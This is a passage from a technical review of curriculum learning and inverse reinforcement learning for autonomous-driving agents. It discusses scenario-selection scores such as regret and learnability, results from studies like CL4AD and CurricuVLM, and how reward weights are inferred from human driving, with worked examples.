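The large difference in speed between CuRLA and SCA can't be credited to the curriculum, because One-Fold CL has the same new speed term and is nearly as fast. CuRLA and One-Fold CL are a cleaner comparison, since they differ only in when traffic is introduced. CuRLA, which introduces it later, drove 2 kilometres per hour faster and a quarter of a lap further in training. However, One-Fold CL spent its first 1,500 episodes in traffic with no penalty for hitting anything. Its lower score may come from habits it picked up then, and an agent with both traffic and the penalty from the start, which Uppuluri and colleagues did not train,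 might have done better.

The evaluation figures are also hard to interpret. Uppuluri and colleagues smoothed their curves with a factor of 0.999, but they evaluated only once every ten episodes, which gave them just 350 points. Under ordinary exponential smoothing, the first point would still have 70 percent of the weight in the final value (0.999 to the power of 350), unless they corrected for it. This could explain why the cars appear to drive so much more slowly in evaluation than in training.

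More importantly, the study reports no collision rate. A collision did not end the episode unless the car then stayed almost still for five seconds, so a car could hit others and still score well on distance and speed. The maximum penalty is also only 1, which is no more than the reward for a single step of perfect driving. Even if the last 2,000 episodes were enough for the policy to adapt fully to the final reward, that reward does little to encourage careful driving.

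### When an early stage does harm

Forgetting is a particular risk with PPO, which discards each batch of drives after learning from it. Once training moves from empty roads to dense traffic, the new batches contain only dense traffic, and the network may overwrite what it learned earlier. A simple precaution is to keep running some drives, say one in five, under the conditions of earlier stages.

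Chen and colleagues tested for forgetting and found little. After training at all three levels, their agent could still follow a bend with no traffic around it, and on the unfamiliar map its total reward in easy traffic was 202, compared with 122 for the agent without a curriculum. Agents trained only at the harder levels drove off the road in the easy setting. This suggests that a hard scenario may not teach everything an easy one does. One possible explanation is that these agents learned to steer by the vehicles around them, which would make an empty road unfamiliar.

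An early stage can also teach a rule that becomes dangerous later. In the second stage of the left-turn curriculum, the single oncoming car always travels at 5 metres per second. If the turning car needs three seconds to clear the lane, it can safely go whenever the other car is at least 20 metres away, because that leaves four seconds. A policy can reach the promotion threshold with this rule without using the other car's speed. In the third stage, traffic moves at 14 metres per second and covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, so the same rule causes a crash. Slowing the traffic to make the task easier removed the need to learn to account for speed, which matters most at the junction. Varying the single car's speed would easily fix this.

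Training on an easier stage does not always help a network learn the next one. Plessen (2017), in *Automating Vehicles by Deep Reinforcement Learning using Task Separation with Hill Climbing*, gives the example of a car manoeuvring in a tight space. To reach the required position and heading, the car has to swing out wide and possibly reverse, whereas in an apparently easier version it only has to drive forward and stop. Plessen argues that a network trained on the easier version is no better a starting point than random weights, because the harder manoeuvre is of a different kind.

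Plessen also tested several curricula. In one, the car initially only had to get roughly to the goal, and the tolerances then became stricter. In another, it first had to match the position, then the heading as well, and finally the speed. He tried these in different orders and saw no consistent improvement, while the easier tasks used up time that could have been spent training on the real one. But his algorithm does not use gradients. It makes random changes to the network's weights and keeps the best result. His tests also had no traffic, so PPO might benefit from stages that did not help here. When the car also had to arrive at a target speed, a sparse reward alone was not enough, so he restricted the speeds it could choose near the goal.

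The designer may also be wrong about what is easy. Anzalone and colleagues describe CARLA's Towns 1 and 2 as two of the simplest available, but both of their agents collided in 78 to 86 percent of cases there, compared with 30 to 33 percent in Town 6. Neither agent had trained in any of these three towns. The difference may be because the tests used the same number of vehicles in every town, which would make a small town more crowded. A designer who started with the "simple" towns would have given these agents some of their hardest driving first. The learner's success rate in each scenario is a better guide to difficulty, and automatic curricula use signals of this kind to choose what comes next.

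## Curricula that choose scenarios automatically

Unsupervised environment design is the problem of matching training scenarios to the current policy. The simulator has adjustable settings, such as the road layout and the number of other cars, and each combination of settings is one scenario (a "level" in that literature). A utility function U(π, θ) rates how much training on scenario θ would improve policy π, and the curriculum favours scenarios with high ratings. Domain randomization is the special case in which every scenario has the same rating.

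Some methods train a second network, the teacher, to produce scenarios. In PAIRED, an early example, the teacher earns reward when a rival policy does well in a scenario and the learner does badly, so it gains nothing from scenarios that neither policy can solve. This takes a lot of compute because it trains three networks at once. The largest driving study so far uses a method that needs less compute and only chooses among existing scenarios.

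### Prioritized level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced this method in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020). It repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. Decide at random whether to try new scenarios or replay old ones.
2. Run the policy in the chosen scenarios and train on the resulting drives.
3. Score each scenario from those drives.
4. Store the scenarios and scores in a buffer and, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adds, discard the ones with the worst scores.
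5. When replaying, favour scenarios that have high scores or have gone unused for a long time.

The probability of replaying scenario i is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{rank}_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \text{rank}_j^{-1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{l - l_i}{\sum_j (l - l_j)}$$

The scenario with the highest score has rank 1. The number of sampling rounds so far is l, and l_i is the round that last used scenario i. The designer chooses ρ, the weight on time since last use, and the temperature β, which sets how strongly the ranking affects sampling. In a buffer of 1,000 scenarios, the top one gets 13 percent of the score-based draws with β = 1 and 0.4 percent with β = 4. Uniform sampling would give it 0.1 percent.

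With ρ = 0.3, the curriculum chooses 30 percent of replays solely by how long ago each scenario was last used. This matters because a scenario's score describes the policy that last drove it, and the current policy may do much better or worse.

The original method trains on both new and replayed scenarios. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues point out that this method has no robustness guarantee, and they propose a modified version that is guaranteed to be robust at equilibrium. The modified version scores new scenarios without training on them and trains only on replayed ones.

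### Regret and learnability

A good score has to separate scenarios that the policy could learn from and scenarios that are merely difficult. The standard answer is regret, the difference between the best achievable expected return in a scenario and the current policy's expected return:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta) = V^{\theta}(\pi^*_{\theta}) - V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

If a perfect driver would average a return of 1 in a left turn and the current policy averages 0.2, the regret is 0.8. If an oncoming lorry will hit the car whatever the car does, the perfect driver and the current policy both average −1, so the regret is 0.

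Nobody knows the best achievable return in a scenario before solving it, so a curriculum has to estimate regret. Most estimates use the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy to predict returns. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts the predicted return from the highest return so far in the scenario. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which drives went better than predicted. A third estimate, AMGAE, averages the size of the prediction errors in both directions.

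Learnability is calculated from the policy's success rate, not its returns. If the policy succeeds in a scenario with probability p, the scenario's learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails.

The next table compares these scores, with returns of 1 for success and −1 for failure, no discounting and accurate predictions.

| Scenario | Success rate | Failure rate | Learnability | MaxMC | True regret |
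|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Half learned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Solvable but never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails by chance half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

Learnability and MaxMC both give no priority to scenarios that the policy has never solved, whether they are impossible or solvable. A solvable one gains priority only after the policy learns the missing skill in other scenarios and then succeeds for the first time during a random or overdue replay.

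Both scores also rank a scenario highly when its outcome depends on luck. Suppose a van hides a motorcycle in half of the runs, and the car can neither check for it nor wait. Training cannot change the success rate of 0.5, so the learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25. Unlike both scores, the true regret would be zero, because the car has nothing left to learn.

In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues compared such scores on a simulated navigation task. All the methods did about equally well on average across the test levels, but sampling by learnability did better on the hardest ones. Sampling by failure rate matched it when the pool contained only solvable levels, but performed poorly when the pool included unsolvable levels, because it kept choosing them.

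### CL4AD and up to 80,000 recorded scenes

In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) added prioritized level replay to the GPUDrive simulator and called the result CL4AD. They trained policies with PPO on 1,000, 10,000 or 80,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, using self-play, in which one policy controls all the vehicles. Each vehicle received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for colliding or leaving the road, neither of which ended the drive. The simulator ran 800 scenes in parallel and replaced them every 2 million steps.

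They compared seven scoring rules:

- three estimates of regret: MaxMC, positive value loss and AMGAE;
- learnability, and a stricter version that counts a success only if the vehicle neither collides nor leaves the road;
- two realism scores, which measure how far the vehicles' positions or actions depart from the recording.

The baselines were random sampling and four fixed orderings, which favoured scenes with many, few, fast or widely spaced vehicles. The next table gives the savings over random sampling in reaching a 99 percent success rate on unseen scenes.

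| Training scenes | Scoring rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Not specified | 1 billion steps, or 77% of the wall-clock time |
| 10,000 | MaxMC or difference in actions | Over 55% of the steps |
| 80,000 | Learnability | 72% of the steps |

If each step took the same time, the first row implies about 1.3 billion steps with random sampling and 0.3 billion with the curriculum. At the reported speed of 2 billion steps in 60 hours, those runs would take about 39 and 9 hours. Updating the scores added only about 1 percent to the training time. The curriculum also helped on a smaller GPU with 100 parallel scenes, where it reached 99 percent success 67 percent faster than random sampling.

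With 1,000 scenes, the curriculum reached the same success rate 40 percent faster than the ordering that favoured scenes with few vehicles and 66 percent faster than the one that favoured scenes with many. With 80,000 scenes, the largest scale, favouring crowded scenes worked as well as the best automatic curriculum, while the other three orderings gave no advantage. A designer could therefore have matched the automatic method at that scale, but would have had to know in advance to favour crowded scenes.

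The reported savings probably overstate the method's advantage somewhat. They come from the scoring rules that did best, and no rule was best at every scale. Koprulu and colleagues also tried four combinations of ρ and β for each rule with 1,000 scenes and kept the one that reached high success fastest in testing, whereas random sampling has no such settings to tune. They trained each version three times, or twice with 80,000 scenes.

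The 99 percent success rate is also weaker evidence of driving ability than it seems. Waymo withholds most of each test recording, and the goals lie where the released part ends, so they are only about one second of driving away, compared with about eight seconds in training. A car that can drive safely for one second may still be unable to complete a left turn. However, the shorter drives don't favour the curriculum over random sampling.

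### Which scenes each score prefers

With 1,000 scenes, AMGAE barely improved on random sampling. Koprulu and colleagues attribute this to its use of absolute values. Suppose the value network predicts a return of 0.8, the car collides and receives −0.75, and the network then predicts 0.6 for the rest of the drive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the prediction error is −0.75 + 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.956. AMGAE counts this as 0.956, so an unexpected crash raises the scene's priority as much as an equally large unexpected success. Positive value loss instead counts a negative error as zero.

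MaxMC was the most reliable estimate of regret across the three scales. The other two estimates depend more on accurate predictions and improved with 10,000 scenes, which gave the value network more varied experience to learn from.

Regret-based scores came to give priority to scenes with more vehicles than average, while success-based scores shifted towards scenes with few vehicles. The latter shift occurs because CL4AD measures the success rate as the fraction of vehicles in a scene that reach their goals. If one of two vehicles fails, the learnability is 0.25, but if one of 20 fails, it is only 0.0475. A scene with a single controlled vehicle always scores 0, because its success rate in each drive is either 0 or 1. A crowded junction where one car crashes in every run can therefore get a low priority.

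Koprulu and colleagues also combined scores from different families by averaging their rankings. Early in training, combining MaxMC with the stricter version of learnability worked at least as well as using either score alone, perhaps because the combination drew on both crowded and quiet scenes. By the end of training, the combinations and their component scores performed about the same.

### Realism scores did not make driving realistic

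Koprulu and colleagues used their two realism scores to select the least realistic drives for the curriculum, but this did not make the policy drive more like a person. They rated the final policies with the metrics of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compare simulated driving with recordings. Higher is better for every score in this table except the position error.

| Training method (1,000 scenes) | Overall realism | Off-road score | Position error |
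|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.689 | 0.901 | 10.3 m |
| MaxMC | 0.657 | 0.804 | 9.2 m |
| Distance from recorded positions | 0.652 | 0.783 | 9.6 m |
| Difference from recorded actions | 0.631 | 0.724 | 9.4 m |
| Learnability | 0.628 | 0.685 | 10.1 m |
| *Recorded drivers* | *0.832* | *0.999* | *0 m* |

Random sampling gave the highest overall realism, mainly because it did better on the map-based scores, which cover leaving the road and distance from its edge. The curricula did slightly better on position error. When the policy controlled only one car and the rest repeated their recorded movements, random sampling's lead on the off-road score grew, with 0.804 against 0.649 for MaxMC, the best curriculum.

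The realism scores failed because a curriculum changes which scenes the policy practises on but not what it is rewarded for. Suppose a car can reach its goal smoothly or with violent steering, in the same time and without a collision, and earns a reward of 1 either way. Even if the curriculum detects the violent steering and replays the scene a hundred times, both ways of driving still earn 1, so the replays don't train the policy to steer smoothly.

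More formally, training on a mix of scenarios with probabilities q(θ) maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\,V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

A policy that is best in every scenario is also best under every mix of scenarios. A term for comfort or speed limits would have to enter V through the reward.

The realism scores sped up training compared with random sampling. Early on, vehicles that stray far from the recording are usually the ones that can't yet reach their goals, so the scores roughly measure difficulty. Once the vehicles reach their goals reliably, the scores mostly measure the difference between what the reward encourages and how people drive, a difference that more practice can't remove.

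### Making new scenarios by mutation

CL4AD can only choose among recorded scenes. These are almost always solvable, because a human driver reached the goal in each one, but they may include few examples of the situations in which the policy most needs training.

*Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, by Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, builds scenarios with a method that extends an earlier one called ACCEL. It represents each junction in the CARLA simulator as a graph whose nodes are evenly spaced along the lanes. Each node is either empty or holds the learner's car, another vehicle or an obstacle. The graph's edges record how the nodes connect, so the program can choose destinations that a car can reach.

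A random generator picks a junction, gives the learner a start and a goal, places the other vehicles and obstacles, and sets each vehicle's destination, speed and offset from the lane centre. An editor then makes small changes to scenarios in the buffer. It can move the learner's goal, change a vehicle's type or speed, or add or remove a vehicle. In the left turn, it might start with a junction the policy sometimes handles and add one faster oncoming car. The idea is that a small change to a useful scenario usually gives another useful one, which random search would rarely find.

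The buffer holds 1,000 scenarios. In 80 percent of rounds, the policy trains on 32 of them and the editor makes two changes to each. In the other rounds, the generator produces new scenarios, which the policy drives only so that they can be scored. A new or edited scenario enters the buffer only if its positive value loss exceeds the lowest in the buffer.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained camera-based policies with PPO on junctions without traffic lights and tested them on unfamiliar junctions. The table gives success rates by traffic density, where 1.0 is the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles for the scenario.

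| Training scenarios | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 45% | 31% | 16% |
| Random | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| Automatic curriculum | 80% | 68% | 56% |

The curriculum's lead over random scenarios was largest in dense traffic. This may be partly because the curriculum gradually added vehicles until its scenes were more crowded than the random ones, so its policy had practised more in conditions like the hardest test. The policy trained on random scenarios was also still improving. At density 0.75, the curriculum's lead shrank from 33 points after a million updates to 13 after two million, and a longer run might have reduced it further.

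All the policies trained for the same number of steps. But the curriculum must also run every new or edited scenario to score it, and if those drives don't count as training steps, the curriculum used more simulation than the baselines. The baselines don't include prioritized replay without the editor, so the experiment doesn't show how much the editor contributed. Even the best policy collided in 44 percent of drives at full density.

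### Aiming new scenarios at a weakness

A numerical score shows that a policy does badly in a scenario but not why. *CurricuVLM* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) diagnoses the failures with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes in images and text. The model describes each crash or other safety violation. After each batch of descriptions, 20 in the best-performing setting, it looks for a pattern and reports whether the danger tends to come from the front, behind, left or right.

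A separate program then changes the path of one nearby vehicle in a recorded scene. It takes a set of plausible paths from a pretrained traffic model and compares them with the learner's recent drives in that scene. It chooses one that is likely in real traffic and would hit the learner's car from the named direction. The share of these altered scenes grows steadily during training, up to a fixed maximum.

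Sheng and colleagues trained on 400 Waymo scenes in MetaDrive and tested on another 100, both as recorded and after their own generator had made them more dangerous. They compared CurricuVLM with TD3, which is its default learning algorithm, and with two other curricula, CAT and CLIC. CAT generates challenging scenarios during training, and CLIC reweights scenarios according to the collision probabilities it predicts.

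| Method | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 without a curriculum | 18.9% | 39.7% |
| CAT | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| CLIC | 15.1% | 26.2% |
| CurricuVLM | 16.0% | 25.1% |

CurricuVLM's lead over CLIC in dangerous traffic is within the variation between training runs, and the test favours CurricuVLM because the generator that made the test scenes also made its training scenes. Its advantage is clearer in route completion, with its cars completing 73 percent of the route in dangerous traffic, compared with 64 percent for CLIC.

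When Sheng and colleagues removed the language model's analysis, the crash rate in dangerous traffic rose to 32.6 percent. When they disabled the car's sensors in one direction at a time, the generator mostly placed vehicles in the blind spot, so the analysis does find real weaknesses. But the generator uses only the direction from the model's report, and the simulator already has each colliding vehicle's position. Counting collisions by direction might have worked just as well, but Sheng and colleagues did not test this.

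The generator also searches for paths that would hit the car if it drove as it has recently, but does not check whether a better driver could avoid the collision. Some scenes may therefore be impossible. The method selects scenes by predicted collisions, so it has no success-based score to filter out the impossible ones.

### Scores that go out of date

With a large buffer, most scores come from an older version of the policy. CL4AD loads 800 scenes every 2 million steps, so going through 80,000 scenes once takes at least 100 rounds, or 200 million steps. PPO updates the policy every 524,288 steps, or about 380 times over that period. A scene that the policy failed 300 updates ago may still rank high even though the policy could now solve it easily.

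In self-play, cars that learn to drive better also change their paths, which creates new conflicts for the others. A crowded junction that the policy had nearly mastered can become difficult again without any change to the scene itself.

Koprulu and colleagues found that a high temperature β helps. Earlier work used values between 0.1 and 1, but they used 2 or 4, which spreads the replays over more scenes and makes an outdated rank less harmful. They also recommend a buffer as large as the training set. In a test with 1,000 scenes, a buffer of 100 reached high success sooner, because the policy returned to each scene more often and the scores stayed up to date. But collisions and off-road driving stayed higher through the first 600 updates, since many of the remaining failures were in scenes outside the buffer.

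### The training mix and ordinary traffic

A curriculum that favours difficult scenarios also makes them more common in training than in ordinary traffic. This matters when the best action depends on something the policy can't observe. Suppose a van hides an oncoming motorcycle in 1 percent of ordinary drives, and turning immediately would then cause a collision. If the curriculum replays drives that ended in crashes, the motorcycle might be there in 30 percent of training drives.

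That is above the 22 percent limit from the left-turn example, so the policy learns to wait behind every van, although it should go in ordinary traffic under the same reward. Here the distortion happens to make the car more careful than a poor reward requires. It could equally make the car too bold if the curriculum drops scenes that the policy has mastered and waiting was right in those scenes.

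In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) at Waymo measured how the mix of training scenarios affects a planner. They used more than 14,000 hours of real driving, cut into ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample, the recording car was the only road user moving. They trained a network on other planners' collisions and near misses in simulation to predict how difficult a segment is. They then trained planners by imitation, not from a designed reward, each on a different tenth of the data, and tested them in closed loop on ordinary traffic.

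| Training data | Collisions | Left the route | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 1.38% | 3.33% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 1.34% | 3.28% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 1.14% | 5.91% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 1.33% | 3.10% |
| 10%, shifting gradually towards hard segments | 1.25% | 1.19% | 2.92% |

Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, so most of the ordinary driving added little. Training on the hardest tenth reduced collisions overall, but on easy segments the planner did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse, particularly at following the route and staying on the road. It also drove only 78 percent of the human driver's distance, compared with 81 percent for a random tenth, which may be a sign of excessive caution. The gradual shift had the lowest failure rate in the table because it kept some easy segments throughout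 training.

When a curriculum changes how often segments appear in training, the standard correction weights each segment by its ordinary frequency divided by its training frequency. Bronstein and colleagues tried this with a curriculum that sorted segments into ten equal groups by difficulty and sampled the groups according to the planner's current errors. The hardest group soon made up at least 75 percent of the training samples, so the full correction gave each of its segments a weight of at most 0.13. The collision rate was 1.99 percent with the correction, which was worse than with random data, and 1.06 percent without it. The uncorrected planner drove as far as the one trained on random data, so in this case the curriculum reduced collisions without making the car noticeably slower.

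## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from driving

Reward shaping and curricula start from a reward that someone has written, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers one from recorded driving. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that economists had been using almost the same mathematics since the 1980s to infer preferences from sequences of choices.

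An inferred reward can apply where copied actions are useless. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If the robot copies actions, it learns to turn right at a particular junction but not what to do at junctions the expert never visited. If it infers a reward instead, it may learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can look for such roads anywhere.

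### Rewards that make the driver's choice the best one

The classic methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights w. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the discounted total of each feature over an average drive. If the expert drives optimally, the weights must satisfy

$$w\cdot\mu(\pi_{\text{expert}}) \ge w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

for every other policy π.

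Suppose a driver approaching the left turn can choose among three trajectories, and the features are progress and hard braking:

| Trajectory | Progress | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's choice | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fast | 1.2 | 1.0 |

If the weight on progress is 1, the driver's choice scores higher than the slow trajectory when the braking weight is above −2, and higher than the fast one when the braking weight is below −0.25. Every braking weight between −2 and −0.25 explains the choice equally well, although the two ends differ by a factor of eight. In other scenes, weights from this range can rank trajectories differently. Between (1.0, 0.2) and (1.1, 0.3), the second trajectory scores higher with a braking weight of −0.5, and the first scores higher with −1.5.

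Weights of zero also satisfy the inequality for any driving behaviour, because every trajectory then scores 0 and the driver's trajectory ties for best.

Abbeel and Ng found a way around this in 2004 with apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy whose features match the expert's and doesn't need the true weights. If the two lists of features differ by at most ε in length, and the true weights have a length of at most 1, then

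$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_{\text{expert}})| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_{\text{expert}})\| \le \varepsilon$$

The policy therefore does almost as well as the expert under any reward of this form. Gammelli and colleagues describe the algorithm as a loop. Each round finds the weights that put the expert ahead of all earlier policies by the widest margin, then trains a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights. The loop stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε.

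In the example, suppose the first policy always takes the slow trajectory. The driver's features exceed the policy's by (0.4, 0.2), so weights of (0.89, 0.45) give the widest margin. These weights reward hard braking, because the driver braked more than the policy, and the next policy takes the fast trajectory. Weights of (0.86, −0.51) then put the driver ahead of both policies, with a margin of 0.24. Under these weights, the driver's trajectory is best, so the third policy copies it. In the next round, the largest possible margin is 0, and the loop stops. Weights of zero also achieve that margin, so the algorithm can return a good policy with a reward that is zero everywhere.

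### Shaping terms leave no trace in behaviour

More recordings narrow the range of braking weights in the example, but they can't remove every ambiguity. Because of policy invariance, a driver with a potential-based shaping reward behaves exactly like a driver without it. In Rawat and Rust's notation, slightly adapted, behaviour can't distinguish the reward r(s, a) from

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

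for any function h of the state, where the expectation runs over the possible next states s′.

The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose a driver approaches a stop line on a dry road, where gentle and hard braking both stop the car in time. The true reward is −1 for hard braking and −5 for sliding into the junction, so the driver brakes gently. The same behaviour fits a reward of 0 for gentle braking, −1 for hard braking and 0 for being in the junction. Ignoring discounting, this is the true reward plus a shaping term, with h equal to −5 in the junction and 0 elsewhere.

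On ice, gentle braking lets the car slide into the junction and only hard braking stops it. The true reward is now higher for hard braking (−1) than for gentle braking (−5), but the inferred reward is still higher for gentle braking (0) than for hard braking (−1). This is because the expectation in the formula for the inferred reward is calculated for a dry road, where gentle braking stops the car. If the shaping term depended on the state the car reached, it would cancel on ice as well.

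Rawat and Rust give a similar warning about a car that learns its reward from city traffic and then drives in the countryside. They cite a 2021 proof that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from behaviour in two environments whose transitions differ enough. Recordings from both dry and icy roads might therefore be enough to identify the reward in the stop-line case. The designer can instead fix the reward of one action in every state in advance. Rawat and Rust call that assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong value still fits the recordings perfectly but makes wrong predictions for new conditions.

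### Maximum entropy and inconsistent drivers

The inequality also assumes that the driver never makes a mistake. Suppose our driver takes (1.0, 0.2) on nine of ten passes through the junction, then brakes late on the tenth and gets (0.8, 0.5), which is worse on both features. The only weights that make both choices best are zero. Maximum-margin methods allow for such mistakes by letting the expert lose some comparisons, with a penalty. But they still look for one reward under which the expert wins clearly, and Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are too noisy for that.

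In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues instead gave every trajectory a probability. Many distributions have the same average features as the driver, and they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages. For a set of candidate trajectories with features f_i, the problem is to maximise

$$-\sum_i P(i)\log P(i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P(i)\,f_i = f_{\text{expert}},\quad \sum_i P(i) = 1$$

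With multipliers θ for the features and ν for the sum, setting the derivative with respect to P(i) to zero gives

$$-\log P(i) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_i + \nu = 0$$

The logarithm of each probability is therefore θ·f_i plus a constant, and

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta\cdot f_j)}$$

The multipliers θ are the reward weights, and better trajectories are exponentially more likely. The same weights also maximise the probability of the recorded choices. For one recording, the gradient of the log-probability is

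$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\text{expert}) = f_{\text{expert}} - \sum_i P(i)\,f_i$$

which is the expert's features minus the features the model expects. If the driver brakes less than the model expects, the braking weight falls.

In the three-trajectory example, θ = (0, 0) makes every trajectory equally likely, so the expected features are (0.933, 0.4). The gradient is (1.0, 0.2) − (0.933, 0.4) = (0.067, −0.2). With a step size of 1, the new θ is also (0.067, −0.2).

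| Trajectory | Score θ·f after one step | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's choice | 0.027 | 0.333 | 0.348 |
| Slow | 0.040 | 0.333 | 0.352 |
| Fast | −0.120 | 0.333 | 0.300 |

After the first step, the slow trajectory is the most likely, because that step changed the braking weight three times as much as the progress weight. Later steps correct this. With only one recording, though, the weights would keep growing, because larger weights in the right direction always make the driver's choice more probable.

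The weights converge when the recorded drivers choose different trajectories. If drivers take the middle trajectory on 70 percent of passes, the slow one on 20 percent and the fast one on 10 percent, the gradient reaches zero at θ = (4.97, −3.67). The braking weight is then −0.74 times the progress weight. The inequality allowed any ratio from −2 to −0.25, and the variation in the drivers' choices narrows that range to a single value, provided the exponential model describes the variation correctly.

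The size of the weights θ reflects how consistent the drivers are. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) includes in its probability formula a factor β that rises as drivers come closer to perfect optimisation. Only the product of β and θ affects the probabilities, so recordings can't separate β from θ, and Wu and colleagues set β to 1.

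Shaping terms cannot be detected here either if every candidate runs until the drive ends. A potential that is zero at the end adds the same amount to each score, and that amount cancels from the fraction. But driving studies often use candidates that last only a few seconds and end in different places. A driver chooses among these partly based on what comes afterwards, so the learned weight on progress also includes the value of being further along that particular road.

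### Safe drivers do not show how bad a crash is

The gradient can change a feature's weight only if the feature's value differs between the driver and the candidates. Suppose the example had a third feature, equal to 1 if the trajectory ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. None of the three trajectories ends in a collision, so the driver's value and the expected value are both 0, and the collision weight stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, the learned reward does not penalize collisions.

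Adding a fourth candidate that collides makes the gradient for the collision weight negative, because the driver's collision value is still 0 but the model gives the crash some probability. The gradient stays negative at every later step, because no finite weight makes that probability exactly zero. The learned weight therefore depends on when training stops. If the other weights stay at zero and the step size is 1, it is about −5.8 after 1,000 steps and −12.7 after a million.

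Regularization, a penalty on large weights, makes the weight settle. A common form subtracts λ times the sum of the squared weights from the log-probability. For one recording of the four-candidate scene, again with the other weights at zero, the collision weight then depends on λ:

| λ | Collision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.01 | −2.1 |
| 0.001 | −3.8 |

The driver's behaviour is the same in every row. If the recordings included crashes, the weight would be finite even without regularization, but the penalty would grow slowly as crashes became rarer. The weight would settle near −8.1 if drivers crashed on one pass in 10,000 and near −12.7 at one in a million, so a hundredfold drop in crashes would raise the penalty by little more than half. The model also treats crashes as choices, although they are usually accidents.

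Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with motorway recordings. They fixed the collision weight at −10 because this modelled the drivers more accurately than learning it. Wu and colleagues used only candidates whose paths avoid collisions, reasoning that this builds in the safety constraint that human drivers already respect. This is a reasonable way to model people, but the learned reward then does not account for collisions, and a planner that uses it has to rule them out by other means.

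A learned reward may capture how closely people like to follow, because safe drivers reveal the gaps they keep. Huang and colleagues include a risk feature based on the time gap to the car in front. Its value is 0.37 at a gap of one second and 0.14 at two. Drivers choose different gaps, and the candidate trajectories include both shorter and longer ones, so training can find a meaningful weight for this feature.

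The designer still has to decide how to weigh a collision against lost time. With the example's weights and a collision weight of −10, a planner that maximises expected reward would accept up to 10 percentage points of extra collision risk for 0.2 more progress. Knox and colleagues' indifference check applies equally to inferred and hand-written rewards.

### Where the candidates come from

The original maximum-entropy algorithm considers every possible trajectory, so it needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. It works backwards through the states to calculate the policy for the current weights, then forwards to find how often that policy visits each state. It also treats random events in traffic as if the driver had chosen them, which biases the model towards risk. A 2010 revision, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the driver's actions.

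A car's position and speed are continuous, so researchers have to approximate the sum over trajectories. The Laplace approximation uses only the shape of the reward near the recorded trajectory. Wu and colleagues object that it requires near-optimal recordings and becomes slow for long ones. Another method finds the best trajectory under the current weights and compares the driver only with that, which ignores other reasonable choices.

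Huang and colleagues sample candidate trajectories instead. Each is a smooth five-second curve defined by a target lane and a target speed within 5 metres per second of the current one. Eleven speeds and up to three lanes give at most 33 candidates. To predict what would happen on each, they let the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements until one gets too close to the car in front, and then control that car with the Intelligent Driver Model. Because those cars can react, the reward can include how hard the driver makes others brake. They divided each car's drive into 50 segments. Learning one driver's weights from 35 of them took about 18 minutes. The planners DriveIRL and TreeIRL also choose among candidates with a learned reward.

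The inferred weights depend on which candidate trajectories are sampled. Suppose the sampler in the three-trajectory example produces ten near-copies of the fast trajectory. Drivers still split their passes 70, 20 and 10 percent, but the last 10 percent is now spread over ten candidates at 1 percent each. The weights change from (4.97, −3.67) to (6.6, −7.0). The braking penalty nearly doubles because the model now has to give each fast candidate a probability of 1 percent instead of 10 percent.

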